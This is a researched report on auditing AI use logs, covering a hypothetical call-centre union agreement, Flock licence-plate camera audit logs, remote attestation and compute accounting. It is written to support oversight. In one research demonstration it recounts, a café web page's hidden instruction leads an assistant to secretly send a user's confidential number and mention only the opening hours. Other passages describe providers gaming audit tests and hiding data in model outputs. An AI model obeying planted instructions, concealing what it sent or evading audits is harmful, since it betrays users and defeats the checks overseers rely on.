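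Network records can help detect undeclared AI tools. Even when traffic is encrypted, the employer's network equipment can usually record which outside services office computers contacted and how much data they sent. If gigabytes went to an AI company that isn't on the agreed list of software, the union has good reason to ask why. These records won't show when a supervisor uses AI on a personal phone or runs a small model on a laptop.

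Employers will have innocent explanations for many gaps, and the parties can test some of these too. In the data-centre design by Cankaya and colleagues, an operator could disguise missing responses as hardware failures. They suggest watching for suspicious failure rates, and estimate a normal rate from Meta's training of Llama 3. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, which implies about 96 failures a day in a data centre with 200,000 chips. The call centre doesn't need such an estimate, because if the employer blames a gap on an outage, the 400 agents will remember whether the assistant was down that afternoon.

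The union can also check the log against events it knows about. If a disciplinary notice quotes a call from 3 March, somebody presumably opened that call, and the log should show who. Union members can also make some requests themselves, note the times and check that the log includes them. If the log omits a tenth of all requests at random, there is only a 12% chance that 20 such requests will all appear. But this test would not detect software that omits only the supervisors' requests.

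### Sampling with a reviewer who misses things

Reconciliation does little to expose false entries, because a request logged with a false purpose appears on the bill like any other. To find false entries, the union has to read the entries themselves.

With 3,200 checks in a month of 600,000 requests, the union had a 96% chance of opening at least one of the 600 false entries. This comes from the sampling formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of false entries (0.1%) and *k* is the number of checks.

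But opening a false entry is not the same as recognising it. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of the false entries, the chance of catching one falls to

1 − (1 − *rp*)^*k*

If the reviewer recognises half of them, 3,200 checks give about an 80% chance, and the union would need 6,400 to get back to 96%. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, 3,200 checks give a 27% chance.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer has some chance of detecting each false entry. A careful supervisor might always add a few calls from other agents to make the request look like preparation for a training session. If the reviewer never recognizes such entries as false, *r* is zero for them, and opening more of them will not catch the supervisor.

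A log can also contain hundreds of false entries even when a sample turns up none. If a perfect reviewer checks 3,200 entries and finds none false, the result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 560 of the month's entries are false.

The union can get by with far fewer checks if it concentrates on the entries most likely to be false. Suppose supervisors make 1,000 of the 20,000 daily requests, or 30,000 a month. If all 600 false entries are among them, *p* rises from 0.1% to 2%. Even a reviewer who recognises only half of the false entries then has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 300 checks. At two minutes each, those checks take 10 hours, compared with more than 200 hours for 6,400 checks drawn from the whole log. The union should still check some of the agents' entries, in case a supervisor borrows an agent's login.

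If the union chooses the sample, the employer may suspect it of going after a particular supervisor, and the union is unlikely to let the employer choose. Cankaya and colleagues use a "coin-flip protocol" to produce random numbers for disguising parts of network traffic, and the same method would work here. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of that number combined with a random string, as before, so that neither can change its number afterwards. Then both reveal their numbers and add them together. If the employer picked 412,339 and the union 377,120, the sum is 789,459. That is more than the 600,000 entries in the log, so they subtract 600,000 and open entry 189,459. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot steer the result.

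### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some employers to keep logs even if they have not promised to. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain uses in employment and law enforcement.

Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An employer's log could apparently comply without any field for the user's purpose or the recipient of the output.

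Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatic logs under its control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but Article 26 does not give those representatives a right to read the logs.

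None of these duties applies yet. As National Law Review explains, an amendment of July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. Under the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

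If the call centre were in Lyon and had installed its assistant in 2026, the employer might therefore never have to keep a log under the Act. The assistant may not even be high-risk, since it is intended to transcribe calls and help agents, not to evaluate them. A union that wants a log will probably have to negotiate one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not stop member states from allowing collective agreements that protect workers better.

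### When the log monitors the workers

A log detailed enough to catch a supervisor also gives the employer a minute-by-minute record of 400 agents. Each agent makes about 50 requests a day, so the log shows when they start, when they pause and how often they need help. A manager could rank the agents by these numbers without breaking the call centre's first limit, which covers transcripts but not the log. The rewritten version of the limit doesn't prevent this either. If the union asks for a log, it should also ask for a ban on using it to assess agents.

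Even then, people find new uses for stored records. Axon's *detailed description of use case draft one customized rules* explains how the company compares AI drafts with officers' final reports to find edits that recur across a department. Axon instructs its AI to leave out personal details, and a second pass merges the findings into general themes. This seems harmless for a whole department and may well improve the drafts, but running the same comparison on one officer's reports would amount to reviewing that officer's performance.

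Defenders of logging can reply that pseudonyms, split access and short retention limit the danger. The European Union's amended AI Act lets companies process sensitive personal data to test AI systems for bias, but only with similar safeguards. Companies must use pseudonyms or similar protection, strictly control and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

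At the call centre, the log could identify agents by code and supervisors by name, since the limit restricts the supervisors. A code alone gives agents little protection, because anyone with the roster can work out which agent was alone on the early shift on Sunday, and a transcript usually reveals who took the call. Recording the time of agents' requests to the hour instead of the second would help, and it would not affect the monthly totals used in reconciliation.

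To strengthen the codes, the employer could hold the coded log while an outside accountant holds the list of names, so that nobody can identify an agent without a reason that the accountant accepts. The Merkle tree also lets the employer open only the 300 sampled entries and keep the other 599,700 closed, while the union can still check that nobody has altered the 300.

Short retention is the hardest of these safeguards to combine with checking because it destroys evidence, as the 30-day rule for transcripts does. The parties could agree that a grievance stops the deletion of relevant entries, but that doesn't help if they have already been deleted. They could also require the employer to issue any warning within 60 days of the call concerned and to keep the log for 90 days, which would give the agent at least 30 days to ask for the entries about that call. Where Article 26 applies, the employer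 would normally have to keep the log for six months anyway.

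## What audit logs showed about licence plate cameras

Many American police departments have real logs with fields similar to those in the invented call centre log, and journalists and residents have obtained them through public records requests. The logs list searches of roadside cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. The cameras photograph passing cars, and AI software reads each plate and records the car's make, model and colour. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. These agencies can search one another's cameras to find out where a car has been.

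An officer must give a reason for each search, and the system records it with the time and the officer's agency. San José Spotlight describes two logs that Flock keeps for a city. The *organisation audit* lists searches by the city's own officers, and the *network audit* lists outside agencies' searches that included the city's cameras.

Many officials believed they had limited what outsiders could do with the cameras. According to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025), a 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing plate data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions. California has banned sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies since 2016, and Mountain View also required its police to approve access for each Californian agency. Dayton, Ohio, prohibited using its data for immigration enforcement. According to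 Michigan Public, Flock says each customer alone decides whether to share data and with whom.

### What outsiders found in public records

Anonymous researchers requested the network audit from the police in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to reporters. It covered June 2024 to early May 2025 and contained millions of searches by police across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes more than 4,000 searches whose stated reasons pointed to immigration, such as "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock, but local officers were running searches for it, sometimes as an informal favour.

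Flock enters each search in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covers, so researchers could use one Illinois city's log to see what police in Florida and Texas were doing. They needed only one police department to release its log.

A nationwide search creates an entry in thousands of cities' logs, so adding up the cities' totals would count it thousands of times. An entry shows only that the search included that city's cameras, not whether they had ever photographed the car.

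Cleveland says it turned on a Flock filter to block immigration searches on 17 November 2025. The city's log nonetheless recorded 163 searches citing immigration between 28 December and 27 January, according to a cleveland.com article that appears in IRTF Cleveland's *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*. The city replied that Flock had mistakenly connected new fire and ambulance drones to its national network for a few days, and that the searches had reached only the drones, which cannot collect plate data. Flock had not confirmed this when the article appeared. If the city is right, all 163 searches should fall within those few days, so the dates in the log can partly test its explanation. A log that listed the devices each search reached would show whether the explanation is correct.

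Signal Cleveland later obtained several months of logs that were more detailed than the version the city had given its council. The only reason listed for more than 60,000 searches was "other". In Shaker Heights, a Cleveland suburb, activists found almost 300 immigration-related searches over three months, and the city then acknowledged that nobody had switched on the filter. Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, reports that a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found searches by 459 outside agencies.

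### What officials found themselves

In June 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced a sample audit of data sharing by 12 local police agencies. WAND reports that the audit found Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) search Illinois cameras, and that Giannoulias ordered the company to cut off access. The audit did not establish why CBP wanted access. Giannoulias did not say whether the agency was after immigration-related information, according to an Associated Press report in Capitol Fax (2025).

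Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had run limited pilot programmes with CBP and another federal agency. Flock paused both pilots.

Dayton's police found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outsiders, and an internal investigation blamed staff who had not properly set up the city's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the city set aside $30,000 for an audit of the logs. In Columbus, a council member asked the police for an audit. It found up to 15,577 searches with a possible immigration purpose, only 20 of them by Columbus police, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026).

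A department can more easily check its own staff, since it can look up their shifts and question them. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 over accusations that included looking up friends and family. The department had learned of the misuse through a Flock audit tool that was then optional. But checking its own staff can cover only a small share of searches. In Cleveland, Signal Cleveland counted nearly 8 million searches between January and mid-May 2026, and the city's own police made about 1% of them.

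### Mountain View's unnoticed setting

Mountain View's police had approved about 75 Californian agencies to search the city's cameras. In January 2026 the police discovered that a "statewide lookup" setting had let other agencies search them too since the programme began in August 2024. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says the setting was active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. The Mountain View Voice (2026), a local newspaper, counted roughly 600,000 searches by more than 250 unapproved agencies in about a year. A nationwide setting had also opened the first camera to federal agencies for three months in 2024.

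The city credits an audit that its police department started itself. The Mountain View Voice reports that its own records request, from the previous July, helped prompt the audit, so the police and the newspaper probably both deserve some credit. The department had been auditing its system all along, but it had mostly looked at searches by its own officers, which were in a different log from the unapproved searches.

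The city says that Flock turned on the nationwide setting without permission. Flock replies in *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (Hassan, 2026) that agencies always control their own sharing settings. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026) cites a clause in Flock's proposed contract with Berkeley that lets the company upgrade its platform without the customer's consent. The board believes this clause enabled the changes in Mountain View and elsewhere. The clause explains how Flock could have changed the setting, but it doesn't prove that Flock did. A log entry showing which account changed the setting, and when, would be much better evidence.

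The purpose of the 600,000 searches also remained unclear, because the police redacted the "reason" field before giving the log to the newspaper, saying it might contain personal information. The city says Flock had not kept the records needed to tell whether any plate information reached the agencies through the federal searches.

### How much a typed reason proves

The "reason" field was good evidence as long as officers didn't expect outsiders to read it. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning any crime. A menu of permitted reasons would have hidden this, because no official would have included those words in it.

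Many log entries gave no useful reason for the search. Dave Maass of EFF estimates that roughly 10% of all searches gave only "investigation" as the reason. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that after the logs became public, a police intelligence centre in the Houston area warned officers about what they typed. The user named in a log may also not be the person who ran the search. ACLU of Colorado reports that police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted sharing their search portal with a federal agent who was running searches for ICE.

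The results of a keyword search also depend on who chooses the keywords. The police in Tiburon, California, and a local newspaper, The Ark, audited the same six months of outside searches. The Ark's report, which Local News Matters republished, identified 41 agencies with potentially illegal searches, and the police identified 23. The Ark counted 16,029 such searches and estimated that a search using the police's keywords would have found about 500.

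Much of that gap comes from a disagreement over what the limit covers. The Ark included searches by task forces in which federal agents work alongside local police, and the police did not. Tiburon's police chief argues that a federal agency's name in the "reason" field does not necessarily mean that officers shared data illegally. So the 16,029 searches need investigating, and some may be lawful. But the disagreement doesn't explain why the police missed 22 of the agencies The Ark found, since 18 of those had used words on the police's own list.

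Flock responded to the immigration searches by restricting what officers could enter when they search. In an email to Californian agencies, Flock Safety (2026) says that since July 2025 a filter has blocked searches whose reasons contain certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare. Since December 2025, officers have also had to choose an offence, such as burglary or theft, from a drop-down menu. Flock says the menu makes audit reports clearer and helps prevent prohibited searches.

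The menu could make the 10% of entries that say only "investigation" more informative, but both changes rely on officers to be candid. If the filter rejects "ICE", an officer can choose "stolen vehicle" and rerun the search. Van Pelt (2025) says in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock does not log the searches its filter flags. If so, the log lacks the rejected first attempt, which Axon's Draft One would have recorded. The Ark also found that many agencies stopped typing a reason once the menu choice was enough. A fall in the number of entries that mention immigration could therefore mean fewer immigration searches or just less informative entries.

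Other records can help test the stated reason for a search. One night in February 2026, a Tiburon sergeant ran 12 searches in about half an hour and gave vehicle theft as the reason. The Ark checked police statistics and dispatch logs and found no reports of stolen vehicles in Tiburon or neighbouring Belvedere in the previous ten months. That would justify asking the sergeant for a case number, though it doesn't prove the reason false, because the car could have come from another town.

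### The names and plates Flock removed

In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and searched plate numbers from the network audit. Its email to customers, which van Pelt quotes, cited officer safety and the protection of active investigations. The email also said Flock would remove the reason officers typed for each search, but some typed words still appeared in 2026. According to Signal Cleveland, a March entry in Shaker Heights' log shows that Cleveland police searched for cars in connection with a "No Kings" protest.

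Flock had reason to worry about the plates. Several police departments had released unredacted logs, and van Pelt had put the data on his searchable website, Have I Been Flocked? 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the releases exposed many active investigations. A suspect could look up a plate and learn that the police were interested in it. The logs could also expose victims and missing people.

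But Flock removed the fields from the copy that police departments use, when it could have removed them only from the copies released to the public. A city now sees a code for each search and has to ask the other agency who ran it. In Tiburon, where outside agencies run more than 200,000 searches a month, checking 1% would take about 2,000 calls. The town's policy requires at least five checks a month. If The Ark's count is right and about 1.3% of searches are suspicious, five random checks have only a 6% chance of including a suspicious one.

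EFF and the ACLU of Northern California argue that the shortened log breaks California law, which requires a record of the username and the plate or other data searched. The change also contradicts the public promise Langley made for Flock in June 2025 that each search and its reason would remain permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched.

### Cancelled contracts and new laws

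The activist group DeFlock, cited by Rankin and Lauer, counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras between January and August 2026. Alexandria, Virginia, decided to cancel its Flock contract in October (Belmore, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*, 2026), and Santa Ana shut down its Flock cameras in November (Elattar, *Santa Ana Shuts Down Flock Cameras*, 2026). Columbus will let its contract expire on 25 December (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026).

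Immigration was not the only reason for ending contracts. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) includes a report that several council members changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. Flock said early that year that it was gaining agencies much faster than it was losing them.

Some states have written rules for the logs. A Washington law in force since March exempts plate data from public records requests but not audit trails (Association of Washington Cities, 2026). Connecticut police must now record their reason for accessing plate data in a criminal investigation, along with any case number. Usage and access logs are public records there if the agency redacts the plate data (Chen, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*,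 2026). However, the law's definition of plate data includes time stamps and metadata, so an agency might try to redact much more than the plates. Oregon now lets residents sue vendors that violate its privacy rules (Nanguneri, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*, 2026). In California, a bill to regulate the cameras failed for the fifth time (LAist, *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*, 2026).

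### Lessons for the design of a log

In August 2026, Flock announced further changes to address the problem that officers write the reasons for their own searches. By 1 January, officers will have to enter a code that ties each search to a case in their own department's records. An audit tool like the one Savannah used will also become mandatory. A case code is harder to make up than a reason like "investigation", and a supervisor can compare the search with the case file. But the city whose cameras the officer searched still can't see that file, and an officer can enter the number of an unrelated case. Cities will also be able to choose which offences outside officers may search for, but this still relies on the officer to select the true offence. The Ark reports that police in Texas tracked a woman who had had an abortion and logged the search as a death investigation.

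At the call centre, the software could require a supervisor who enters "training" to add the number of a session the training department has already scheduled. The union could then check whether the transcripts were relevant to the session's subject.

The Flock case also shows the risk of letting the vendor control the log format. One update shortened the logs of thousands of police departments. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board wants Flock to obtain the city's written consent before it changes features that affect access or sharing, and a similar clause could cover the fields in the log. The call centre's agreement could list those fields and treat a missing field as a breach, even if the vendor removed it. The employer would then have a reason to demand that the vendor also promise to keep them.

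Finally, someone other than the vendor should keep a copy of the logs. In March 2026 a reader of van Pelt's website compared logs he had downloaded from Flock's public portals on different days. *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* gives the log for West Des Moines, Iowa, as an example. Between downloads, about 3% to 7% of the entries that should have stayed the same disappeared, and an equal number of new ones replaced them. This may be because the portal draws on several databases that are not always all available. Nobody has confirmed that the same thing happens in the network audits police use. A city could find out by saving its network audit every day, or it could have Flock deposit a daily hash with an outsider, as the call centre's employer does with the union.

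## Proving which software ran, with attestation and network records

A deposited hash shows whether anyone has changed the call centre's log, but the employer's software writes the log. If the employer installs a version of the assistant that scores agents and leaves the scoring requests out of the log, every hash will still match. The union therefore also needs evidence of which software is running. *Remote attestation* can provide this without giving the union access to the machine.

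### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner. Suppose the union and the employer have approved version 4.1 of the assistant, which has no scoring module. The check would go like this:

1. An expert reads the source code of version 4.1, builds the program from it and computes a hash. Both sides keep this hash as the reference.
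2. When the assistant starts, the machine hashes each piece of software as it loads, from the firmware to the program and its settings. The combined result is the *measurement*.
3. The union's computer sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is the *attestation*.
5. The union's computer checks the signature using the chip manufacturer's certificate, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
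6. It then checks that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference.

Without the random number, the employer could save a good attestation from January and send it again in March.

If version 4.2 adds a module called "coaching insights", the measurement no longer matches the reference. But a security patch also causes a mismatch, and the check can't distinguish between the two. If the check fails after every routine patch, the union will soon start ignoring it. The agreement should therefore require the vendor to show the expert each update before installing it, with a short grace period for urgent security fixes.

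A measurement covers only what the machine loads at startup. It won't show an add-on that version 4.1 downloads an hour later, so the expert has to check that the program can't download add-ons after startup.

The measurement also has to cover the settings. An attestation that covered only Flock's program would have missed Mountain View's "statewide lookup" setting for all 17 months. With a language model, the written instructions and output filters can matter as much as the program. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting to the filtering and sampling rules as well as the model. It also proposes a signed log of every change and independent reviewers who would compare the running configuration with the declared policy.

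### Whom the union still has to trust

The union has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys can vouch for a fake chip. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation therefore moves the trust from the AI provider to the chip company. Sometimes one company has several roles, as in the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), where Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the cloud service. The paper suggests repeating the check on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But a break in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the confidential data. Researchers have found security flaws in protected hardware before, so the union should also ask whether the manufacturer still considers the version in use secure.

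The expert who read the source code could have missed something, or the employer could have chosen the expert. An employer that controls the reference could also approve a scoring version after installing it. Bicakci warns of a similar conflict of interest when a grant agency maintains its own list of approved versions, and would prefer that an independent custodian keep the list. At the call centre, the outside accountant who holds the list of agents' names could keep the reference too.

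### Tying an answer to the approved software

An attestation shows the union that the approved software started on a certain machine, but not that a particular list of an agent's mistakes came from that machine.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that makes this connection, for AI companies that want to prove that the model they offer is the one that passed a safety test. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted, to a protected environment, so that neither has to reveal its material to the other. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result. When a user later asks a question, a protected environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the published result. It returns the answer with a signature that covers the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

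They tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, and 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It worked, but slowly. The protected version produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) produced 202. At those speeds, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes instead of one second. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with protection, $2.61 on a comparable processor without it and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's summary gives the protected version's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the unprotected processor. The paper's prices give a ratio of 48 for the protected version. Protection only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the total overhead to perhaps five times.

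Bicakci's grant agency would produce a signed record for each application. With it, an appeals board could make five checks without seeing the model:

- The signature comes from genuine protected hardware.
- The agency used the approved model and scoring rules.
- Nobody has changed the output since.
- The application is the file that the applicant submitted.
- The timestamp is older than the dispute.

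The agency would publish the hashes of the model and rules when it adopted them. It could then keep the rules secret from applicants but could not replace them unnoticed. Bicakci has not measured the speed or cost of the design.

The design also seems to have a gap, because the record enters the agency's log only after it has left the protected environment. An agency could apparently evaluate an application three times, log the score it liked and discard the other two, and the logged record would pass all five checks. The call centre's employer could likewise hand over only the signed answers it liked, because the signatures show that those answers are genuine but not that the set is complete.

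### Recording data before it leaves

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built CORDE, a system that prevents this kind of omission. An AI assistant runs in a protected environment that even its provider cannot look into. Before anything derived from a user's messages goes to the provider or a third party, the software must record the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read. If it can't write the entry, it doesn't send the data.

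A second protected environment keeps the log and numbers each user's entries. When a user asks for the log, this environment signs the number of the latest entry. If that number is 12 and entry 7 is missing, the user knows the log is incomplete. Before sending any data, the user's computer checks which log the assistant writes to, so the provider cannot write entries in one log and show the user another.

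In a demonstration, a user gave the assistant a confidential reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it. The assistant sent the number and told the user only the opening hours. The log gave the reason for the outgoing request as "execute the model-selected external tool", which does not explain why the number was sent. The user could still recognise the leak because the log also recorded the request's contents, including the number.

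The researchers then ran 723 tasks in which the assistant used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The tasks took an average of 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, a difference of 0.44%. Both versions ran on protected hardware, so this difference reflects the time added by recording disclosures and excludes any slowdown from the protection. The simulated services received 13,402 requests, and each one matched an entry in the log. The model completed only 13% of the tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE.

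CORDE's users have to trust the hardware and whoever reviewed the code. The design also assumes that the provider will not hide data inside innocent-looking messages, and it does not cover what recipients do with the data.

The bigger problem for the call centre is that CORDE protects the person who types the request, so an answer returned to that person does not count as a disclosure. If a supervisor asked for a list of an agent's mistakes, CORDE would record nothing. The union would need a version that treats the transcripts as the agent's data and the supervisor as an outside recipient. Agent 217 could then look up a record showing that, on 12 March, Supervisor 14 received text drawn from 50 of the agent's calls, with "training" as the stated purpose. Covering reports on a whole team would take further work, because CORDE does not yet handle data from several people at once.

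### Code and purpose

If the call centre installs all of this, the union can show that the approved build, which has no scoring module, produced every answer in the log. If a disciplinary notice contains a list of errors that matches no signed answer, the list came from somewhere else, and the union has good reason to ask the manager where.

Attestation can't show whether the manager also used a different AI system. If the manager pasted the transcript into a chatbot on a personal phone, the assistant's attestations would still be valid, because nobody tampered with the assistant.

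A manager may not even need another tool. The approved build will summarise 50 calls for a training session, and a supervisor can then go through the summaries by hand and mark the mistakes. The same code runs whether the summaries are used for training or to justify a dismissal, so attestation can prove which code ran but not what its output was used for. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, acknowledge a similar limit in their own proposal, since nobody can observe malicious intent on a chip. Otsuka and colleagues observe that even an AI agent with flawless credentials can exceed its mandate right after presenting them.

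Attestation is therefore most useful for limits that the parties have already turned into properties of the software. The rewritten agreement forbids software that lists an individual agent's errors and requires the deletion of transcripts after 30 days. An expert can check that the approved build refuses requests for such lists and deletes old transcripts, and attestation can then show that this build is running. The original promise not to use transcripts for discipline has no equivalent in code. Neither does the Pentagon's promise not to use OpenAI's models "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, since attestation could show that a particular filter was running but not what an analyst intended.

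### Checking a service without the vendor's help

A union cannot set up attestation alone, and usually the employer can't either, because the AI runs on a vendor's machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use, based on what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered. It rates running a model with attestation as "near-term", or about two to three years away. A certificate for every answer, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, needs perhaps five to ten years of research and development. Amazon and Google already rent out protected machines, but neither offered this protection through its main AI service. Ansari attributes the delay to the vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. Microsoft, which was not among the four, has a service that runs models in protected environments, and Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI and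 Anthropic are working on similar ones.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found ten cryptographic or hardware methods of protecting customers against the provider, all of which require the provider's cooperation. Customers have reason to check what they are getting. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services claiming to be compatible with vendors' official ones.

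Zhou and colleagues found one way for customers to check a model's identity on their own. The customer asks the service the same questions many times and statistically compares the answers with those of a known copy of the model. With an average of ten answers per question, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting an altered model. The test requires a copy of the model, which vendors of closed models do not provide. Customers of closed models can only check whether the service's answers have changed since an earlier test.

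*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper version for customers who can query a deployment they trust, such as the vendor's own. It compares single-token answers and needs at most a few hundred tokens per audit. The paper also discusses a dishonest provider that recognises the test questions and sends only those to the real model. An employer that knew which account belonged to the union's expert could do the same. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) aims to prevent this by making the provider commit to a trace of the model's internal activity when it answers, rather than producing one later on request. This adds at most 2.1% to the computing but again requires the provider to take part.

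Song's design needs the provider's cooperation but no trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. After answering a question, it produces a mathematical proof that a random sample of the computing steps agrees with the committed model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. One version of the system took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

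Most of this research is for customers who suspect they are paying for a large model and getting a small one. Such a swap matters less to the union, because the model the employer declared may itself be able to list an agent's mistakes. These tests could reveal that the employer had switched models, but not what supervisors asked the model to do.

### Showing that nothing else ran

To rule out a second, secret scoring program, the union would need an account of everything the machines did. Researchers have worked out how this might be done, mainly for treaties between states. In their typical case, a government promises not to train a model above a certain size and has to show its rivals that it hasn't.

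Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would issue signed *workload receipts* recording which data the chip processed and how. The receipts can be combined to keep details private. For example, the processors can add up how much computing three chips each contributed to a model, so that the checker learns only that the total was below the limit.

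To show that nothing else ran, the owner adds up the receipts and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. The researchers call this *compute accounting*. Suppose one chip runs the call centre's assistant and processes 2,000 tokens a second. The day's 20,000 ordinary requests, at 1,500 tokens each, take a little over four hours, and the second processor can confirm that the chip was idle for the rest of the day. If a hidden program also made 20 lists of agents' mistakes, reading 100,000 tokens for each, the chip would have been busy for about 17 minutes that no receipt covered.

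The union could notice 17 minutes on a chip that worked only for the call centre. But vendors normally process many customers' requests together on the same chips, and the other customers will not want the union to see their receipts. Compute accounting also doesn't help if a supervisor gets the list from the approved assistant, because that work has a receipt too.

The enclosures and their processors do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and need occasional physical inspections.

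Since any one method could fail, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking that are largely independent of one another:

| Layer | What it would use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Records made by the AI chip itself | The checker may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
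| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use | Checkers probably need separate trusted computers to analyse them |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence | What governments find out on their own | Outsiders cannot easily check it |

Some of the sensor work has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a chip for AI data centres. Such measurements may help show whether a chip was training a model when its owner said it was only answering requests.

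Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest.

### Hashing all the traffic

In the network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. When the checker challenges a hash, a secure facility reruns the corresponding declared work and compares the results without showing the data to the checker.

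The operator may worry that the devices are spying for the checker, and the checker may worry that the operator has rigged them. The design therefore splits the light in the optical fibres, so that each side gets its own copy of the signal and neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The operator can see that the checker receives only hashes, and the checker can see whether the operator has altered the hashes.

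The design depends on several assumptions:

- Guards or inspectors make sure that nothing leaves by another cable or by radio.
- The operator keeps the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires.
- The secure facility can reproduce the model's answers almost exactly.

The last assumption is a problem, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an answer slightly. An operator could use this variation to hide about a tenth of a bit of secret data in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues hope to prevent most of this leakage by making the models' calculations exactly repeatable.

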